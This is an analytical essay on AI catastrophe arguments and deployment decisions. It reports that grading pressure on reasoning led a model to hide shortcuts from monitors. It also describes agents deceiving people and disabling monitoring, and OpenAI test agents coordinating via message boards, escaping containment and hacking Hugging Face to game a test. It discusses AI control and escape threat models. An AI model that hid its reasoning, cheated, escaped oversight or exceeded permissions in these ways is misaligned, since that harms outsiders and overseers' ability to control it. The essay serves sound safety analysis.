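A careful developer still needs reliable evidence of risk. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

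In terms of the inequality for a single developer, they thought the possible loss was small, but didn't think anyone had shown that misalignment was unlikely. This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable. A company used to releasing models on these grounds may find it awkward to explain why it shouldn't release the next one on the same grounds.

Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

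One of the most promising ways to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally let the grading process penalise a model for shortcuts it mentioned in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions over the run, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

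If we treat those features as a count of shortcuts, and begin with 100, the figures work out roughly like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Taken silently | 11 | 46 |

Cheating increased, but a monitor for admissions would have shown a slight improvement, and a count of words about cheating would have shown a large one. This resembles Carlsmith's worry about penalising lies, but the model needn't have planned this, since a penalty on mentioning shortcuts is enough to make silence about them score better. The penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions, because they stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning.

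Google discovered the effect because it could compare the reasoning with the solutions. That comparison isn't possible when nobody can check the work independently. Anthropic made the same mistake, according to Mowshowitz's review of the August risk report, which says the company exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

Tests can also come too late to inform a release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

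Testing can also miss rare failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a failure happens once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of missing it, but a product with a million uses a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

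People disagree about whether an incident is a warning even when everyone can see what happened. Calvin complains about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic said that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic was judging a model it sells, and it later walked this claim back. The misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet by mistake, which explains how it could reach outsiders but not why it hacked them. Its motive is hard to judge because it had instructions to break into something and had been told that it was in a simulation.

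Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it has the same weakness. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold is about the pace of research and doesn't measure misalignment, but it is still less useful as a warning if Anthropic decides when it has been met.

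### What outsiders get to see

Almost everything in this record is public because a company chose to publish it or let someone else publish it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't share all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives a team from METR access similar to an employee's and lets METR publish conclusions.

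This helps, but readers still have to take a lot on trust. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid accelerating other developers. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the argument.

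Other developers publish much less. Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents they studied. Anthropic appears often in this section partly because it discloses more, so the number of examples doesn't show that its models are worse than those of companies that disclose nothing.

It is hard to tell whether the missing evidence would make companies look more or less cautious. They have little reason to announce that they scrapped a suspicious model, so the public record could make them look more reckless than they are. But they also have little reason to announce that they released a model over a tester's objections, unless the result becomes a scandal. For example, the GPT-4o testers' unease became public only after users had complained about the update.

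### Self-driving cars

Carlsmith expected in 2021 that self-driving cars would be quite safe by the time people used them widely. This was a test of ordinary caution, since the cars would be valuable long before they were safe. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now provides a good deal of evidence. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

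So Carlsmith's expectation has held up well, at least for this company, but there have been exceptions. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets. The cars had a good record but had behaved badly in some situations, and the state could bar them from freeways without deciding whether they were safe in general.

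A developer of AI agents has fewer of these advantages. Most states don't license agents, there is no agreed human record to compare them with, and an agent, unlike a car, can behave more carefully when it recognises a test. Even for cars, experience provides much less evidence about the worst outcomes than about common ones. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate 270 million miles would produce about three deaths. That is too few to compare fatal crashes with much confidence, though the same mileage produces enough injuries for a comparison. A company can learn from injuries because it and most of its customers survive them, but the argument for AI catastrophe is about a failure that nobody could record and learn from in this way.

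## Harm that comes before release

The most serious problem for a separate premise about deployment is that an AI system might do great harm without anyone deciding to release it. In that case, even perfect caution about releases would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Carlsmith calls this *unintentional deployment*. He counts it as a kind of deployment, so his premise 4, which is about deployed systems, could be true even if nobody released anything. But he thinks deliberate deployment is the greater risk.

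He also admits that deployment is often gradual, but treats it as a single moment, like a product launch, to keep the argument simple. That simplification leaves out any influence the system has before the launch.

In one of his comparisons, engineers make a virus that could kill nearly everyone, and he writes that the building where they store it should be able to survive a nuclear attack. Most of the danger would come from making and keeping the virus, even if everyone agreed never to release it. Unlike a stored virus, a capable AI agent would also try to escape.

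### Five kinds of deployment

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), Critch and Krueger (2020) classify the ways people could end up deploying an AI system that humanity would not survive. Such a system would be *prepotent*, their term for AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humans have and that no group of humans could stop. The classification also covers systems that become this dangerous after release.

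Their classification is a series of questions about the developers. Each case belongs to the first type that fits.

- **Uncoordinated development.** No single team is mainly responsible. For example, one group releases a system that lacks some important ability, another publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the system finds the algorithm and uses it.
- **Unrecognised prepotence.** One team is responsible but doesn't realise how powerful its system is or will become. It may have skipped the tests, or the system may have hidden its abilities.
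- **Unrecognised misalignment.** The team knows the system is extremely powerful but wrongly believes that its goals are safe.
- **Involuntary deployment.** The team understands the danger and doesn't consent to the deployment. Someone may release the system by mistake, thieves may steal it, or the system may get itself deployed. A system already in use may also become dangerous through events its developers didn't intend, such as a war that leaves humanity less able to cope with it.
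- **Voluntary deployment.** The team knows the danger and goes ahead, because it doesn't care about human survival, hopes to threaten an enemy, or has fallen for a bad argument.

Some cases that threaten a premise about release decisions fall outside Critch and Krueger's category of involuntary deployment. If a system escapes from a team that wrongly thought it was aligned, they classify this as unrecognised misalignment, although nobody released it. This is because they sort cases by what the developers knew before sorting them by whether deployment was voluntary.

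### If building is enough

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares place the danger even earlier. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost all mental work.

One argument for catastrophe before release is that developers grow an AI through training rather than designing it, so they can't choose the goals it ends up with. It will probably have strange goals that don't depend on human survival. It will also be much better than people at finding routes to power, including routes nobody has thought of. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. The methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake. On this argument, once a company has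 built a superintelligence, deciding not to release it comes too late to prevent catastrophe.

In a short review of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill objects that it implicitly assumes a discontinuity in AI progress. If progress is gradual, developers should see clumsy escape attempts by weaker systems first, which is why Garfinkel is optimistic about warning shots.

Another reply is that building a system doesn't automatically give it access to the world. Researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research have developed an approach called *AI control*, which aims to prevent serious harm even from a system that is trying to cause it. For example, a weaker but more trusted model can check the system's work and send anything suspicious to a human. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that such measures won't contain a system vastly cleverer than the measures' designers.

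Both sides could be right about different systems, since control may work on a system about as capable as its overseers and fail on one far more capable. To see what this means for the deployment premise, let *u* be the chance that a misaligned system gains dangerous influence before anyone decides whether to release it, and let *r* be the chance that someone releases it if it has not gained that influence by then. The total chance that it gains such influence is *u* + (1 − *u*) × *r*, assuming that release is enough for it to do so.

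| Chance of influence before release (*u*) | Total if developers are cautious (*r* = 20%) | Total if developers are reckless (*r* = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 81% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 95% | 96% | 99% |

Caution about release prevents most of the danger in the top row but makes almost no difference in the bottom row, where building and release could be treated as one step with little loss to the argument. So anyone who keeps a separate premise about release has to believe that developers can usually contain what they build.

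### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a small number of staff used. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another.

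On July 8, agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving one another messages on a message board. They also got onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and obtained some private data. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until July 20. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale but was running with some safeguards switched off.

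The agents were trying to pass a test. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI emphasises their search for answers online, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many already had a way to produce the required answers but wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had got them. Some agents refused to take part in the attack because they thought it was unethical, but of 533 agents already on the message board when it began, over 90% joined in.

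The incident involved misaligned behaviour with real victims, though it wasn't an attempt to take over the world. No one had decided to release the internal model, so a premise that covers only release decisions would have missed the main cause of the incident.

Yet people did make decisions along the way, and some of them had seen warning signs. In late May, during training, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board during a test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the company found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, the day before the agents began rebuilding their message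 board.

OpenAI had received the warning, but it says the leaders handling the July 5 alert didn't realise the message board existed or why it mattered. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response from the investigation, so the account of what staff knew comes from OpenAI alone.

Carlsmith expects developers to control a system better during testing than after deployment. In July, the agents had fewer protections than they would have had in OpenAI's customer products, because the company wanted to measure what its models could do without them. It later found that its standard instructions and software for customers could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but monitoring wasn't running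 on these tests.

The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about building. People who expect gradual progress would predict an early, survivable warning like this one, and OpenAI had controls it hadn't used. But a system well short of superintelligence escaped its test environment, and people continued the tests after seeing signs of trouble. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get.

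### What changed afterwards

OpenAI shut down the internal model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In August, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of the month, its largest planned training run was still on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

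OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued while its significance was unclear.

The new approach was soon tested when another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The pause is better evidence of restraint than a written policy, but it followed another containment failure.

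OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company says it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is useful only if somebody gives the order, and the staff on call in June did not give one.

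The incident also prompted a bill and a lawsuit. On July 23, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill cites the break-in and would require large developers to have technical means of throttling their systems. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the suit succeeds, developers will have to consider the cost of harm to outsiders when deciding how to run a test, as well as whether to sell a product.

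In Europe, the dispute is about whether the law covers such tests. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests at OpenAI and similar ones at Anthropic. But the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to test its agents in isolation, but they ended up on another company's servers, so it seems possible to argue either way about whether the tests were exempt. The exemption may also be harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

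A premise limited to release, like a law that applies only when a product goes on sale, rests on the assumption that whatever happens earlier concerns only the developer.

### Use inside the company

Internal deployment, the use of a system inside the company that built it, comes between testing and release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that companies are likely to use their most advanced systems internally first, especially to speed up AI research, and that outsiders have little oversight of this. A misaligned system used this way could influence the design of its successors even if the company never released it to customers.

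Internal use can also expand without anyone making an obvious decision. An engineer lets an agent edit one project, a colleague gives it access to the computing cluster, and a few months later the company depends on it. Apollo advised against deploying the early version of Claude Opus 4 even internally.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed the risks from misaligned agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agents taking egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and agents could disable or fool it.

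These findings came before the July break-in and fit it well. The break-in also wasn't unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks. So far, the evidence suggests harm before release is a recurring problem, but the agents involved have been trying to complete tasks rather than gain lasting power over people.

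### Four decisions instead of one

Human choice doesn't disappear from the argument when a system does harm before release. People still decide whether to train the system, what access to give it during tests, whether to use it internally and whether to release it. A premise that covers all four could read:

> If people can build highly capable agents and want them, but find them hard to align, someone will train, test, use internally or release a misaligned agent under conditions that let it gain dangerous influence over the world.

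"Dangerous influence" here means enough influence to do great damage unless somebody stops the agent. The premise doesn't require anyone to know that the agent is misaligned, or to intend it to have that influence. Training a misaligned agent doesn't make the premise true unless the conditions also let the agent gain dangerous influence. Yudkowsky and Soares think any conditions would let a superintelligence do so. People who trust AI control can disagree with them about this premise while agreeing about the demand for agents.

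The July case is a small-scale test of the wording:

| Decision | What OpenAI did | Part in the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Trained a model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and unintentionally rewarded some cheating | Probably made the behaviour more likely |
| Test | Ran it without the usual protections, and resumed after signs of trouble | Gave the agents their opportunity |
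| Use internally | Let a small number of staff use it for research | No known part |
| Release | Never released it | None |

The four-decision premise fits the case, except that the damage was far smaller than in the argument for catastrophe. The premise also helps identify what could have gone differently. A stricter launch review would not have affected the internal model, but monitoring the tests or stopping them in June might have prevented the break-in.

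The decisions also affect one another. OpenAI says agents already had an unauthorised message board and internet access while the internal model was in training. Its review found that some serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common over one of the training runs involved, so the agents may have brought habits from training into the tests. An estimate of the risk of testing that ignored what the model had learned in training would have been too low.

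The new premise merges four claims, so it is fair to raise the same objection against it as against merging two. A forecaster can address this by estimating the risk from each decision separately and then combining the estimates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a misaligned agent gains dangerous influence during training, 10% during testing if it hasn't already, 15% through internal use if it still hasn't, and 40% through release if it hasn't by then. The chance that it gains such influence at some point is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.6, or about 56%, whereas a forecaster who considered only release would have said 40%.

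This calculation has the opposite bias from the multiple-stage fallacy. Any one of these routes is enough, so a forecaster who is reluctant to assign very low probabilities will raise the total by listing more routes.

Demand also affects each decision differently. Customers' wishes directly affect release, and the usefulness of agents to a company's own staff directly affects internal use. Demand affects training too. OpenAI trained for persistence because persistent agents are valuable. But no customer was waiting for the internal model, and stopping the test in June would probably have caused OpenAI little more than some delay. The decision to continue is easier to explain if staff underestimated the danger than if the company accepted it for profit.
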